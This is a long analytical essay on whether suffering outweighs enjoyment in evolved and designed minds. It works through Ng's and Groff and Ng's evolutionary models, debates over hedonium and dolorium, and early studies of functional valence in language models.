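Suppose that using *C* units of resources produces a feeling of strength ln(*C* + 1). An animal that uses 3 units to enjoy a success and 3 to suffer from a failure has feelings of about +1.39 and −1.39, a gap of 2.77. Producing the same gap with enjoyment alone would take 15 units. Rewarding success and punishing failure therefore takes fewer resources than rewarding success twice as strongly.

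Selection favours a large gap between how success and failure feel because the gap makes an animal try. If success feels like +2 and failure like −1, an effort that raises the chance of success by one percentage point improves the animal's expected feeling by 0.03, whether the chance rises from 1 percent to 2 or from 50 to 51. Ng's calculations gave the same mix of feelings for animals that understood their odds and animals that didn't, though he had at first thought the two would need different mixes.

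In the model, an animal succeeds if it survives to mate and fails if it doesn't, and most animals fail. Ng reproduces figures showing that a starling lays four to six eggs per clutch, an American lobster produces 8,500 eggs each time it spawns, and an eastern oyster produces at least 500,000. If a population is stable, only about one daughter of each breeding female survives to breed.

Let *n* be the number of failures for each success, *E* the resources spent on the enjoyment of one success, and *S* the resources spent on the suffering of one failure. If the function *f* converts resources into strength of feeling, selection makes *f*(*E*) + *f*(*S*) as large as possible for a given total of *E* + *nS*. An extra unit of resources for each failure uses up *n* units for every success. At the best split, the last unit spent on a failure must therefore add *n* times as much feeling as the last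 unit spent on a success:

*n* × *f*′(*E*) = *f*′(*S*)

Because returns diminish, this means spending less on each failure than on each success whenever *n* is above 1. Species that fail more often should suffer less from each failure relative to how much they enjoy each success. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species and said he had not expected it.

He then argued that this fairness doesn't fully balance suffering against enjoyment. When there are two failures for each success, each failure feels weaker than the success, but he concluded from a diagram that the two failures together outweigh it. This result, which he called the Buddhist Premise, assumes only that suffering and enjoyment take about the same resources to produce and that both have diminishing returns.

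### The mistake in the proof

The diagram misled Ng. He and Zach Groff showed in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* that diminishing returns are not enough to make suffering exceed enjoyment. If returns diminish slowly, selection shifts so much of the budget from failures to successes that enjoyment exceeds suffering. The table shows the result for three possible functions with diminishing returns, assuming two failures per success.

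| Feeling produced by *C* units | Strength of one success compared with one failure | Two failures against one success |
|---|---|---|
| *C*^0.75 | 8 times | Enjoyment leads, 4 to 1 |
| *C*^0.5 | 2 times | Equal |
| *C*^0.25 | 1.26 times | Suffering leads, about 1.6 to 1 |

Groff and Ng replaced Ng's condition with a stricter one, under which total suffering exceeds total enjoyment if the square of the function also has diminishing returns. *C*^0.25 meets this condition because its square, *C*^0.5, has diminishing returns, but *C*^0.75 fails because its square, *C*^1.5, has increasing returns. Few people have an intuition about the square of a feeling, and no biologist has measured the function, so Groff and Ng recommend being agnostic.

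### The corrected model with a logarithmic function

To see how the balance might vary between species, Groff and Ng tried the function ln(*aC* + 1), where *a* determines how much feeling a unit of resources produces. They chose a logarithm partly because perception is roughly logarithmic. People notice the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres about as easily as between lines of 100 and 110. Reported life satisfaction also rises roughly with the logarithm of income. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff says that both analogies require huge leaps and that he uses the function only to explore the model.

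They also repaired the budget. Ng's version fixed the total for one success and its *n* failures, so with five failures six animals had to share it, and raising the failure rate also made every animal poorer. Groff and Ng give each animal an average budget *M*. Selection then maximises

ln(*aE* + 1) + ln(*aS* + 1), subject to *M* = (*E* + *nS*)/(*n* + 1)

The solution takes three steps:

- At the best split, *aE* + 1 = *n*(*aS* + 1). Call the left side *K*, so that *aS* + 1 = *K*/*n*.
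- Multiplying the budget by *a*(*n* + 1) gives *aM*(*n* + 1) = (*K* − 1) + *n*(*K*/*n* − 1), so *K* = (*aM* + 1)(*n* + 1)/2.
- The enjoyment of one success is then ln *K*, and the suffering of one failure is ln(*K*/*n*).

Adding up *n* failures, subtracting one success and dividing by the *n* + 1 animals gives the average excess of suffering over enjoyment:

[(*n* − 1) ln *K* − *n* ln *n*]/(*n* + 1)

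In a species with ten failures per success, if *aM* is 1, *K* is 11, and each success brings enjoyment of 2.40 while each failure brings suffering of 0.10. Ten failures add up to about 0.95, so enjoyment exceeds suffering by 0.13 per animal. If *aM* is 3, *K* is 22, and the values rise to 3.09 and 0.79. Ten failures then add up to 7.88, so suffering exceeds enjoyment by 0.44 per animal. Tripling the budget reverses the balance even though the animals die young just as often.

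The failure rate can also change whether enjoyment or suffering is greater. If *aM* is 1.5, enjoyment exceeds suffering by about 0.02 with two failures per success, but suffering exceeds enjoyment by about 0.05 with ten. Groff compares a species in which 50 of every 100 young die with one in which 99 do, and notes that each death in the second species should involve less suffering. With *aM* at 3, suffering per failure falls from 1.39 in the first species to 0.70 in the second, but total suffering per 100 animals hardly changes, going from 69 to 70. Suffering exceeds enjoyment in the second species because only one animal in 100 survives, which reduces total enjoyment from 69 to 5.

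The formula stops working if the budget is too small. With ten failures per success, *aM* must be at least 9/11, or about 0.82, because below that the solution allocates a negative amount to each failure. Selection would then allocate nothing to failures, and dying young would feel neutral. For species with enormous numbers of young, the threshold approaches 1. Groff and Ng say that as *n* rises without limit, the balance approaches ln((*aM* + 1)/2), which can be positive or negative. But it is negative, meaning enjoyment exceeds suffering, only when *aM* is below 1, where the formula no longer applies. So in this version of the model, enjoyment can exceed suffering in an oyster-like species only if a failure feels like nothing or almost nothing.

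What *M* represents in a real animal is unclear. It could be the intensity of an animal's experience, in which case the more intensely animals feel, the more the balance shifts towards suffering. Larger animals might have larger budgets, but they might also need more resources to produce the same feeling, which would lower *a*. Groff warns against attaching much meaning to *M*.

### What the model implies about single events

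In the logarithmic model, the strength of a success minus the strength of a failure is ln *n*, where *n* is the number of failures per success, whatever the budget. With ten failures per success, the success is stronger by 2.30. The two feel equally strong when they are equally common, and a failure feels stronger than a success only when failures are rarer.

If a typical wild animal is one that fails, Groff and Ng's model predicts the reverse of the intensity asymmetry for the two events it covers, so dying young should feel less intense than surviving to mate. This is an inference from their equations, and Groff and Ng don't claim it themselves. They compare total suffering with total enjoyment, and discuss the intensity of each failure only because it affects the total.

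That prediction depends on treating a whole life as one event. For a hare that crosses a field with a 1 in 41 chance of meeting an eagle, *n* is 1/40, so dying feels stronger than crossing safely by ln 40, about 3.7. If *aM* is 1, the two feelings are 3.71 and 0.02. As in the fitness argument with an expected baseline, the rarer outcome produces the stronger feeling, so shorter periods favour stronger pain. Unlike that argument, the budget model doesn't include the amount of fitness at stake, so a failure that destroys four offspring feels no worse than one that destroys a single meal, if the two are equally common.

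The model also assumes that suffering and enjoyment take equal resources. Ng thought suffering was unlikely to take much less than enjoyment and might take more. But if selection limits excess pleasure more strictly than excess pain, a unit of resources spent on suffering reduces fitness less than a unit spent on enjoyment. Let *c* be the ratio of the first reduction to the second. In the logarithmic model, the failure feels stronger than the success whenever *nc* is below 1. With ten failures per success, *c* would have to be below a tenth. With one failure for every two successes, the failure would feel stronger even if a unit spent on suffering reduced fitness by almost twice as much as a unit spent on enjoyment.

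### Harms that can't be avoided

People who discuss wild animals sometimes now use the corrected model to argue that nature is less cruel than it looks. They reason that if an animal is almost certain to die young, its death shouldn't hurt much. Gloor (2026), in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, calls this the Evening Out Argument and thinks it is very weak.

Gloor finds weak or absent pain most plausible in adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and mainly need to mate, so an intact leg is of little use to them. There are also anecdotes of praying mantises that go on eating or mating despite severe injuries, though they may be suppressing pain rather than lacking it. A female sea turtle can have hundreds of young, and nearly all of them die early, but a turtle that survives may live for another 50 to 80 years and needs its flippers throughout. All the turtles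 that breed are survivors that benefited from feeling pain, and Gloor sees no reason why a hatchling caught by a bird should feel less of it.

In the model, each kind of event can have its own strength of feeling, but a turtle has one pain system for every bite it receives. This objection is strong if hatchlings have the same nervous system as adults. It is weaker if the capacity to feel develops with age, and needs can differ greatly between life stages, as they do in mayflies. Mayfly nymphs live much longer than the adults, and Gloor notes that the nymphs spend more of their time on maintenance and avoiding danger.

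Gloor's second example is hunger. The pain of a burn teaches an animal to avoid burns, so it is useless if the animal can't avoid them. Hunger instead makes the animal look for food now, and an animal that got used to hunger would stop looking. Fear in places with predators may work the same way, because it keeps prey watchful even when no predator is near. Gloor expects lasting states like these to be unpleasant more often than pleasant, because a body can be in trouble in many ways, such as being cold, thirsty, hungry or exposed, but has only a few ways to be just right.

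This refutes the claim that common harms lose their usefulness, but Ng's model doesn't rely on that claim. In the model, suffering from a common event is weaker because the animal has to produce it more often, as with an animal that is hungry for 90 hours out of 100. Selection could still make that hunger mild, as long as it outweighed whatever else the animal might want to do. Gloor is right in practice if an hour of strong hunger uses too few resources, compared with the danger of starving, for selection to weaken it.

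Constant fear is also harder to observe than hunger. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, accept that prey animals breed less and feed in different places when predators are around. But they point out that an animal could do this out of caution without being constantly afraid, and that selection should tend to limit chronic stress because it harms the body.

### Suffering that selection ignores

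A budget model assumes that selection adjusts feelings until their benefits justify the resources they use. Gloor lists kinds of suffering for which this seems false. An animal can't groom away parasites inside its gut, and the parasites often do better if their host stays alive, so the discomfort can last a long time. Old animals develop arthritis after they have had most of their young, when selection has little effect on them. In such cases the pain serves no purpose, but preventing the malfunction would be harder than tolerating it. He adds that an animal in constant pain can often still breed, while an animal in constant bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive. This resembles Christiano's argument about pleasures that animals could exploit.

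The path evolution has taken also matters. Mal Graham, a researcher on wild animal welfare who discussed Groff's talk with him, gave the example of the human spine. No engineer would design it for an animal that walks on two legs, but natural selection had to modify what our ancestors already had. Feelings may be constrained by their history in the same way. Groff agreed, and said that even economists often assume that people find the best option when they have only found one that is better than the nearby alternatives.

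Gloor suggests that separate systems control fear and physical pain, so evolution may not be able to adjust suffering as a single quantity either. If selection weakened an animal's fear to save resources, the animal might take more risks and get hurt more often. He adds that the balance between suffering and enjoyment would apply only in conditions like those in which a species evolved. Domestic cats, for example, descend from wildcats of the Near East and North Africa and are often slightly cold in ordinary homes.

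These objections are convincing reasons not to use the model to predict how much a particular animal suffers. They are weaker evidence that suffering is greater than the model suggests, because some of them could also apply to enjoyment. For example, an inherited system might produce more pleasure than an animal needs, just as it might produce more pain. Chronic pain is the exception, since Gloor has a good explanation of why it has no pleasant equivalent.

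Another objection, from a reader of Groff's blog, is that animals in harsh places might try harder to survive if they suffer more intensely, so frequent danger might go with stronger suffering. The model excludes this because it fixes the budget in advance. If selection could enlarge the budget where motivation matters most, a species with many deaths might have a larger *M*. With ten failures per success, a larger *M* would shift the balance towards suffering.

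### How much weight the authors give the model

Groff has been as sceptical of these models as most of his critics. In *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* (2019), he writes that both Ng's model and the corrected one are probably "deeply flawed". His reasons include path dependence, changing ecosystems, and disputes over how to define suffering and enjoyment. He stresses that suffering may still predominate, and that the paper shows only that the 1995 proof fails. When Tomasik told him that he had always found the original proof too speculative, Groff replied that arguments of this kind deserve little weight.

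Whether feelings use resources at all is uncertain. Groff told his audience that the model would give infinite amounts of both suffering and enjoyment unless the burden of feelings grew with their amount. Something must limit feelings, but it needn't be energy. Strong feelings may also distract an animal or have other side effects, and these could differ between pain and pleasure, which would undermine the assumption of symmetry.

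The animal welfare philosophers Veit and Browning (2021) are harsher. In *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, they describe Ng's model as speculative and driven by intuition, and criticize his paper for containing no empirical data and not engaging seriously with the work of animal welfare scientists. They add that people still repeat its conclusion despite the correction. Groff suspects the same. Few people mention the proof in conversation, but many articles cite Ng, or cite several others who all cite Ng, so the mathematical error may have influenced people who have never seen the equations.

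### Whether dying young means a life of suffering

In Ng's equations, animals suffer from failing to breed. Real animals feel hunger, cold and bites, not the lack of descendants. Graham gave the example of ants, most of which never reproduce and aren't obviously worse off for it. Beausoleil, Mellor and colleagues (2018), in *“Feelings and Fitness” Not “Feelings or Fitness”*, likewise note that failing to reproduce doesn't in itself indicate any particular bad experience.

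Browning and Veit argue that an animal that dies young may first have enjoyed food, warmth and exploring. They also doubt that its death is as painful as it looks. The explorer David Livingstone said that being caught by a lion felt dreamy, and he noticed his injuries only after he escaped. Rats that encounter cats become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks opioids reverses the effect. But other survivors of attacks report extreme pain and terror, and nobody knows which reaction is more common in prey. Browning and Veit don't claim to have shown that wild lives are good on balance. They think researchers need to measure the feelings of particular species, and Gloor agrees that studying individual animals is a better guide than cost-balancing arguments.

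Browning and Veit's most useful point is that even if most lives are bad, total suffering may not exceed total enjoyment. They take an example from the philosopher Oscar Horta, in which a cod lays two million eggs and two of the young survive to adulthood. If a tenth of the eggs hatch, and each hatchling has a tenth of an adult's capacity to feel and suffers for ten seconds before it dies, their suffering is equivalent to 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, of adult suffering. The two survivors live for 16 years each, or 11,680 days together. If the suffering has the maximum intensity of 100 and the survivors' lives average only +0.1, enjoyment totals 1,168 and suffering about 231. The ratio is about five to one, though Browning and Veit give it as more than eight.

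The result of this example depends on its assumptions. If hatchlings felt as much as adults do, suffering would outweigh enjoyment by two to one. The ratio would also be two to one if the worst pain were ten times as far from neutral as the scale allows, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's work on ratings suggests it could be, because suffering would then rise to 2,310. Researchers therefore need to know the intensity of the worst moments, among other things, to work out the total. They can't work backwards from the total to the intensity unless they already know how long everything lasted.

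### Totals and peaks

Ng gives an example in which the birth rate changes whether a brood's total welfare is positive or negative, even though the strength of each feeling stays the same. Suppose that an animal that survives to adulthood has a lifetime welfare of +2 and one that doesn't has −1. If each adult has ten young and three survive, the brood's total is −1. If each adult has five young and two survive, it is +1.

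In Groff and Ng's model, the total and the peaks can even point in opposite directions.

| Failures per success | *aM* | One success | One failure | Stronger single event | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.40 | 0.10 | Success | Enjoyment |
| 10 | 3 | 3.09 | 0.79 | Success | Suffering |
| 1/10 | 1 | 0.10 | 2.40 | Failure | Suffering |
| 1/10 | 3 | 0.79 | 3.09 | Failure | Enjoyment |

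Suffering predominates in the second row although the good event is about four times as strong as the bad one, and enjoyment predominates in the fourth although the bad event is about four times as strong as the good one. Someone who learned that suffering predominates among wild animals therefore could not infer from that alone which feeling was stronger.

The reverse inference fails too, because the worst pain may be rare, perhaps even because it is strong. In the discussion of his post, Gloor mentions an argument that animals learn to avoid pain and seek pleasure, so punishments become less frequent and rewards more frequent. A commenter replied that many painful situations are hard to avoid however well an animal has learned.

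An evolutionary balance between suffering and enjoyment applies to lives in which an animal's surroundings determine how often each state occurs. Someone trying to make an animal suffer could keep it in its worst state, so what matters for threats is how bad that state is, not how often a cod or a turtle would naturally experience it.

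## Whether the asymmetry would carry over to designed minds

Nearly all the evidence on pain and pleasure comes from brains that natural selection shaped. Someone who builds a mind on a computer might be able to choose how strongly it feels, and would have no obvious need to make its worst feelings stronger than its best ones.

### Pleasure and pain per joule

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman makes the best-known argument for expecting symmetry. The Sun gives off vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and very efficient computers could run copies of animal nervous systems on much less energy than the animals use. A programmer could then reduce the software to whatever produces feeling. Shulman calls matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy hedonium, and matter arranged to produce the most pain dolorium. According to the *Hedonium*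 entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, he coined the word "hedonium", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later used in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Shulman uses *H* for the units of pleasure that hedonium produces per joule, and *D* for the units of pain that dolorium produces per joule. If a civilisation uses *a* joules for hedonium and *b* joules for dolorium, then

net pleasure = *a* × *H* − *b* × *D*

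The total is positive when *a*/*b* is greater than *D*/*H*. Suppose the civilisation uses three joules for hedonium for every joule for dolorium. If *H* and *D* are both 1, every four joules produce a net pleasure of 2. If *D* is 10, they produce a net pain of 7. Shulman thinks the lives of humans and other animals would hardly affect this total.

Shulman expects by default that *H* equals *D*, because pleasure and pain make similar demands on a mind. Each has to be open to reflection and connected to decisions and memory. The argument from fitness stakes doesn't apply, because the maker of hedonium doesn't need to steer behaviour and can set pleasure to its maximum. He infers that the future could be good on balance with only a little more hedonium than dolorium, which even weak benevolence might provide.

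This is a good reason not to project human experience onto every possible mind, but a weaker reason to think that *H* and *D* are equal. Someone who knows nothing about two metals has no reason to guess that the first has a higher melting point, but shouldn't assume that their melting points are the same. *D* could be ten times *H*, or a tenth of it. In his reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding similarly objects that Shulman assumes the symmetry without arguing for it.

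### Whether bad states are easier to produce

Gwern, the commenter who pointed out how easily pain starts, saw no reason to expect symmetry between pain and pleasure, because far more physical states are deadly than healthy. When Shulman replied that he had already dealt with evolutionary arguments, Gwern answered that his argument was about entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. If pain goes with disordered states and pleasure with ordered ones, pleasure will be harder to create and maintain than pain in any mind.

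Shulman agreed that a healthy organism is more ordered than a damaged one. But he thought pain accompanies disorder in animals only because evolution favored linking pain to damage, and that the maker of an artificial mind need not do the same.

His answer is convincing, and there is a further reason to accept it. Damage is a kind of disorder, but feeling pain takes an organised, working brain. A corpse, for example, is more disordered than a wounded soldier but feels nothing. Random patterns in a computer's memory presumably feel nothing either, so dolorium might be as rare an arrangement as hedonium. Being unpleasant also doesn't make a particular pattern easier to write into memory.

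Gwern then asked whether they were discussing minds cut off from the world or connected to it. If a mind has goals about the outside world and accurate information about it, making it happy takes as much order as arranging the world to suit it. Shulman did not answer this in the comments. Gwern's point is correct for minds with demanding goals, and such a mind would usually be easier to disappoint than to satisfy. It doesn't apply to hedonium, whose pleasure needs no outside cause. Makers could also choose goals that are easy to meet. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes a digital mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars, or for someone to press a certain red button at least once. Gwern was talking about goals that people would care about, and these may not be among them.

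### What *H* and *D* measure

Knutsson (2017) doubts that Shulman's question is clear enough to answer. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, in units called "fearons" and "pridons". Nobody could answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each, and he thinks pleasure and pain have much the same problem.

The usual proposal, to count the smallest differences a subject can notice, becomes even less clear for future hardware. A machine built to have as many noticeable steps of pain as possible might score very highly without seeming to suffer severely. Knutsson also asks whether "optimised" means the best that physics allows or the best that someone is likely to build.

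Shulman says that the symmetry seems to hold when judged by data such as agents' choices and the number of neurons involved. Knutsson doesn't see how existing choices support it, since they come from humans and other animals. If anything, those choices are evidence of an asymmetry, because people want about three happy lives to make up for each miserable one. Shulman can reasonably set such choices aside as products of evolution, but then he can't also use them as evidence that *H* equals *D*.

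*The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* partly answers the problem of units by defending dimensionalism, the view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. On this view they are more like heat and cold, which share a unit, than like fear and pride. But the two sides can share a unit without being equally long. Temperature, for example, can't fall below about −273 °C but has no comparable upper limit.

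Even if *H* equals *D*, the worst pain could be much more intense than the best pleasure. Knutsson points out that hardware optimised for total pleasure might produce a lot of mild pleasure instead of a little intense pleasure. Suppose that running a mind at all takes 9 units of energy per second, and that using *C* more units gives it a feeling of strength √*C*. The table shows how much feeling each unit of energy produces.

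| Extra energy (*C*) | Strength of feeling | Feeling per unit of total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

The most efficient strength is 3 for both pleasure and pain. So if pleasure can't go above 10 in any mind but pain can reach 100, *H* still equals *D*, even though the worst pain is ten times as far from neutral as the best pleasure. Conversely, if both can reach only 10 but pain has a strength of 2√*C*, the extremes are equally far from neutral and *D* is twice *H*. Shulman's default therefore doesn't settle whether the intensity asymmetry holds in designed minds, though his remark that much more intense pleasures are possible is relevant.

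Knutsson adds that *H* and *D* leave out the work of developing the hardware and software, which might be easier for pain than for pleasure. This difference would matter most to someone with few resources. Suppose developing hedonium takes 1,000 units of energy, developing dolorium takes 10, and each further unit produces one unit of feeling. Someone with 1,100 units could produce 100 units of pleasure or 1,090 of pain. Someone with a million could produce 999,000 of pleasure or 999,990 of pain, which is almost the same.

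### Comparing suffering and happiness part by part

Tomasik avoids the problem of units by comparing the processes that make up suffering and happiness. If each part of suffering has a mirror image in happiness, a maker who can build one should be able to build the other. These are some of the parts he lists, with the main points from a dialogue he wrote between a defender and a critic of symmetry:

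| Part | In suffering | In happiness | Are they mirror images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | The brain combines signals and judges the situation painful | The brain combines signals and judges it pleasant | Yes, with the sign reversed |
| Learning | Less inclination to repeat the action | More inclination to repeat it | Yes, with the sign reversed |
| Hormones and bodily changes | Stress hormones, faster heartbeat, wider pupils | Other hormones and partly different changes | No, they differ in kind |
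| Behaviour | Trying to escape | Trying to continue | Disputed |
| Thoughts and plans | "This is awful", and how to make it stop | "This is wonderful", and how to make it last | Mostly |

The defender of symmetry replies that hormones and heartbeat are probably not most of what makes suffering bad. The critic thinks that avoiding something may be a different kind of impulse from seeking it. Tomasik also cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 2006 that pain and pleasure both narrow attention, affect learning, and push aside almost all of a person's other goals.

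Tomasik concludes that pain and pleasure seem fairly symmetric in principle, with some differences in kind. The comparison is stronger evidence that intense pleasure is possible than that pleasure and pain have equal maximums. A maker who can strengthen each part of pain could presumably strengthen the matching part of pleasure. But nobody knows which parts determine intensity, and they could include a part of one that has no counterpart in the other.

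Attention might set the same limit on pleasure and pain, since a mind can't give more than all of its attention to a feeling. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a larger, "more conscious" mind could still contain a greater amount of a feeling that already fills its attention. If so, the limit would depend on the size of the mind, and there would be no clear reason for it to differ between pleasure and pain.

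A designed mind's testimony would be weak evidence of how intense its feelings are. Tomasik notes that a computer can print a statement that an experience is worth being tortured for. Such a statement is evidence only if it reflects the processes underneath it. The mind's choices would also be weak evidence, because a programmer could make it accept torture in exchange for anything.

### Minds that have to do something

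Hedonium has no job to do, but most designed minds probably would. Their makers would face some of the problems that natural selection faced. In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert, who imagines trying to build a robot that learns only from pleasure:

- If the robot enjoys caring for an injured leg, it will try to get injured.
- If it enjoys escaping injury, it will look for danger to escape from.
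- If it enjoys being safe, it may neglect an injury that happens by accident.

Schubert then considers moving every feeling up the scale, so that an injury feels mildly pleasant and everything else feels better. The robot would still cry out and struggle to get help, and Schubert doubts that its pain would be gone. Tomasik agrees, because he thinks that feelings depend on how a mind works, and adding the same number to every reward doesn't change that. Other changes could reduce suffering more. Tomasik gives the example of a teacher who can get pupils to work either by entertaining them or by threatening to fail them, with similar exam results. He doubts that a functioning civilisation could eliminate pain, but thinks it could greatly reduce it.

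This argument implies that working minds may need bad states, but not that those states must be extreme. Vinding argues that they might be, because suffering that overrides other concerns seems to have helped animals survive and could also help minds that compete with one another in a technologically advanced future. He suggests that beings designed to be as motivated as possible might even suffer as intensely as possible.

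Competition would not necessarily have the same effect on digital minds, because copying changes what is at stake. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a digital worker. If it deletes one copy, it can replace it. If one copy does so well at a new task that the company orders 10,000 more, the gain is 10,000 times the loss. Even if a scandal led the company to delete every copy, the loss would be 1,000 copies, a tenth of the gain. If feelings matched these stakes, the worker's best pleasure would be stronger than its worst pain, as with the elephant seal that wins a beach.

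Severe pain can also leave a worker unable to work. Natural selection may have tolerated disabling pain, but a company designing a mind would have a reason to remove it. Vinding's argument is stronger for minds whose makers can't tell useful pain from useless pain, or don't care.

Competition might also keep hedonium and dolorium scarce. Another commenter on Shulman's essay argued that if many groups spread through space and compete, the ones that use their resources to reproduce will outgrow the ones that use them to produce feelings. In that case most of the pleasure and pain in the future would belong to working minds, and evolutionary arguments would be more relevant to the total than Shulman thinks.

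### Whether anything lies above neutral

If pleasure is only relief, as Vinding suggests, no designer could give a mind a state better than neutral, and the intensity asymmetry would hold in designed minds as well as evolved ones.

Vinding supports this with reports from meditators. Roger Thisdell says he has experienced many kinds of intense bliss, including from deep meditative absorption, MDMA and 5-MeO-DMT, but argues that pleasure as something positive doesn't exist. Vinding adds that several traditions of careful introspection seem to have reached similar conclusions.

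Reports from people who have felt extreme bliss are useful, since the usual reason for doubting this view is that its supporters can't imagine anything better than calm. But these people are few, and they aren't a random sample. Some of the traditions also teach that craving is the source of suffering, so their students may learn to interpret bliss as relief. Others, such as the patient with ecstatic seizures who felt an immense joy, describe bliss differently. The disagreement may be about how to describe bliss, in which case more reports won't settle it.

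Vinding also argues that happiness and suffering would not be morally equal even if they were equally intense. If happiness could cancel out suffering, it would in theory be right to torture some beings to please others. Supporters of symmetry blame evolution for people's reluctance to accept symmetry. Vinding replies that evolution has also given people a powerful urge to go on living, which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls "existence bias". This urge may incline them to believe that happiness makes up for suffering, and the habit of using positive and negative numbers might do the same. These biases concern how people value experiences, so they are not evidence about how intense the experiences can be.

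Tomasik, who also gives priority to preventing suffering, accepts more of Shulman's view. In *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?*, he grants that future minds could probably feel happiness at least as intense as torture, though he doubts that anyone will choose to create it. Shulman had suggested that Tomasik would care less exclusively about suffering if he had felt both extremes. Tomasik agrees that he might, but says that part of happiness is wanting it to continue, so feeling it might simply give him a new desire. He compares this to feeling an intense desire to make paperclips and still wanting to make them afterwards. But torture could also simply give someone a new desire, so experiencing agony would be no better a guide to the moral importance of agony than experiencing bliss would be to that of bliss.

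### Biological minds

How much the evidence on evolved minds applies to a future mind depends on where that mind comes from. It applies fully to humans and other animals as they are now, and to their descendants as long as nobody alters them much. In these minds, the worst pains are probably more intense than the best pleasures, though by an unknown factor.

Technology could change this. Jo Cameron's mutations show that a person can live with much less pain than usual, and gene editing has already reduced pain in mice. Raising the limit on pleasure may be harder. Shulman and Bostrom note that loosening the controls on human pleasure, such as boredom and tolerance, might take brain surgery or extensive work with drugs. Radical changes could also destroy a person's identity or other things people value about being human. Shulman and Bostrom expect that building a new mind with a better balance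 of feelings would be cheaper than rebuilding an existing one.

### Minds copied from brains

A sufficiently accurate computer copy of a human brain would presumably answer questions about cluster headaches and weddings as the original would, and turn down the same bets. If it felt anything, its worst and best states would be as far from neutral as the original's. The evidence on intensity and the evidence from brain scans and injuries would therefore apply to it almost in full. If Shriver is right that pleasure and pain are different kinds of experience in humans, the copy's would be too.

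The evidence on how often feelings occur and how long they last would apply much less to the copy. An operator could activate the copy's brain directly, without an injury or a meal. The operator could also save and restore the copy's state, so that the copy never got used to anything. In the opponent-process example, a drug user's high shrank from +8 to +2 over a year, but an operator who restored the copy after each high could give it +8 every time. Chronic pleasure, which no human has, would then be as easy to arrange as chronic pain.

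A copy would also let researchers look for states that a living brain rarely or never reaches. If Christiano is right that natural selection limited how easily we reach intense pleasure more than how intense pleasure can be, researchers might find pleasures far beyond ordinary ones. They might also find pains worse than any people have reported. An operator could go further and strengthen the copy's connections, but each change would make the mind less like the original brain and the human evidence less relevant.

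### Minds designed afresh

We can learn very little from ratings, trade-offs and brain anatomy about a mind that copies nothing from a brain. Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could give such a mind pleasures as rewarding as the worst torments are aversive, and that bliss or misery outside human experience might be possible too. This is the best argument that the intensity asymmetry could disappear. The remaining reasons to expect an asymmetry are general, such as Schubert's robot problem and Vinding's point about competition, and they apply to minds that do work, not to hedonium.

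But many digital minds may not have a designer in this sense. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts on computer systems with subjective experience. The respondents thought that brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience, but that the first digital minds would probably come from machine learning. The median respondent estimated that 37 percent of digital minds would be created on purpose, though many answers were close to none or all. If a mind emerged by accident from training, nobody would have chosen its best and worst states, so there would be no reason to expect them to be equally far from neutral. It is also unclear whether training would favour pain, as natural selection seems to have done.

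Caviola and Saad also asked what share of all digital minds' welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to individuals with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5 percent and the most common was zero. Some respondents doubted that a capacity 1,000 times a human's is meaningful. Others thought extra computing power might produce finer distinctions between feelings without making them much stronger. These doubts apply to pleasure and pain alike, and the survey did not ask whether the capacity would be larger for one than for the other.

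The respondents leaned slightly towards expecting digital minds to have good lives overall, although 20 percent expected the opposite. Their reasons were mostly about how people would design and treat these minds, which affects how often good and bad states occur more than how extreme they can be. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) avoids the question of capacity and mainly estimates the number of individuals.

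### Early measurements in language models

Some researchers have started looking for something like valence in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three of these studies. All three look for functional valence, meaning internal states that do what pleasantness and unpleasantness do in people, whether or not the model feels anything.

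Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, recorded one model's internal activity as it read stories about 171 emotions. The main difference between the patterns had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Han and colleagues trained a small model to move through a maze in which one kind of tile earned a reward and another a penalty. The model's patterns for reward and penalty were almost exact opposites, which suggests that both lie on a single scale. Animals, by contrast, seem to have partly separate systems for pleasure and pain.

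Ren and colleagues gave models pairs of conversations, presented as the models' own, and asked which had made them happier. They also asked the models to rate conversations from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47 and agreed more closely in larger models.

Williams thinks these studies have found internal states that are positive or negative and vary in strength, but does not think they have found valence. The states could instead be preferences, judgements about what is valuable, or a model's beliefs about how the character it is playing would feel. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether activity along the pleasant–unpleasant scale made the model try to get more or less of anything, which is a large part of what pleasure and pain do in animals.

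The studies also don't show how far the best and worst states lie from neutral. A scale from 1 to 7 with neutral at 4 makes the extremes look symmetric whatever the underlying states are like, as it does with human ratings. Pairwise comparisons don't have this limit, and Ren and colleagues estimated a zero point for them. But the most extreme results depend on which conversations they included. If they had used many conversations with cruel users and few with delightful ones, the worst result would probably have been further from zero than the best.

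A fairer comparison would search for the best and worst inputs with the same method. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues report developing inputs that raised their measure of wellbeing, then reversing the method to produce inputs that lowered it. They warn against researching the second kind without strong support from the research community.

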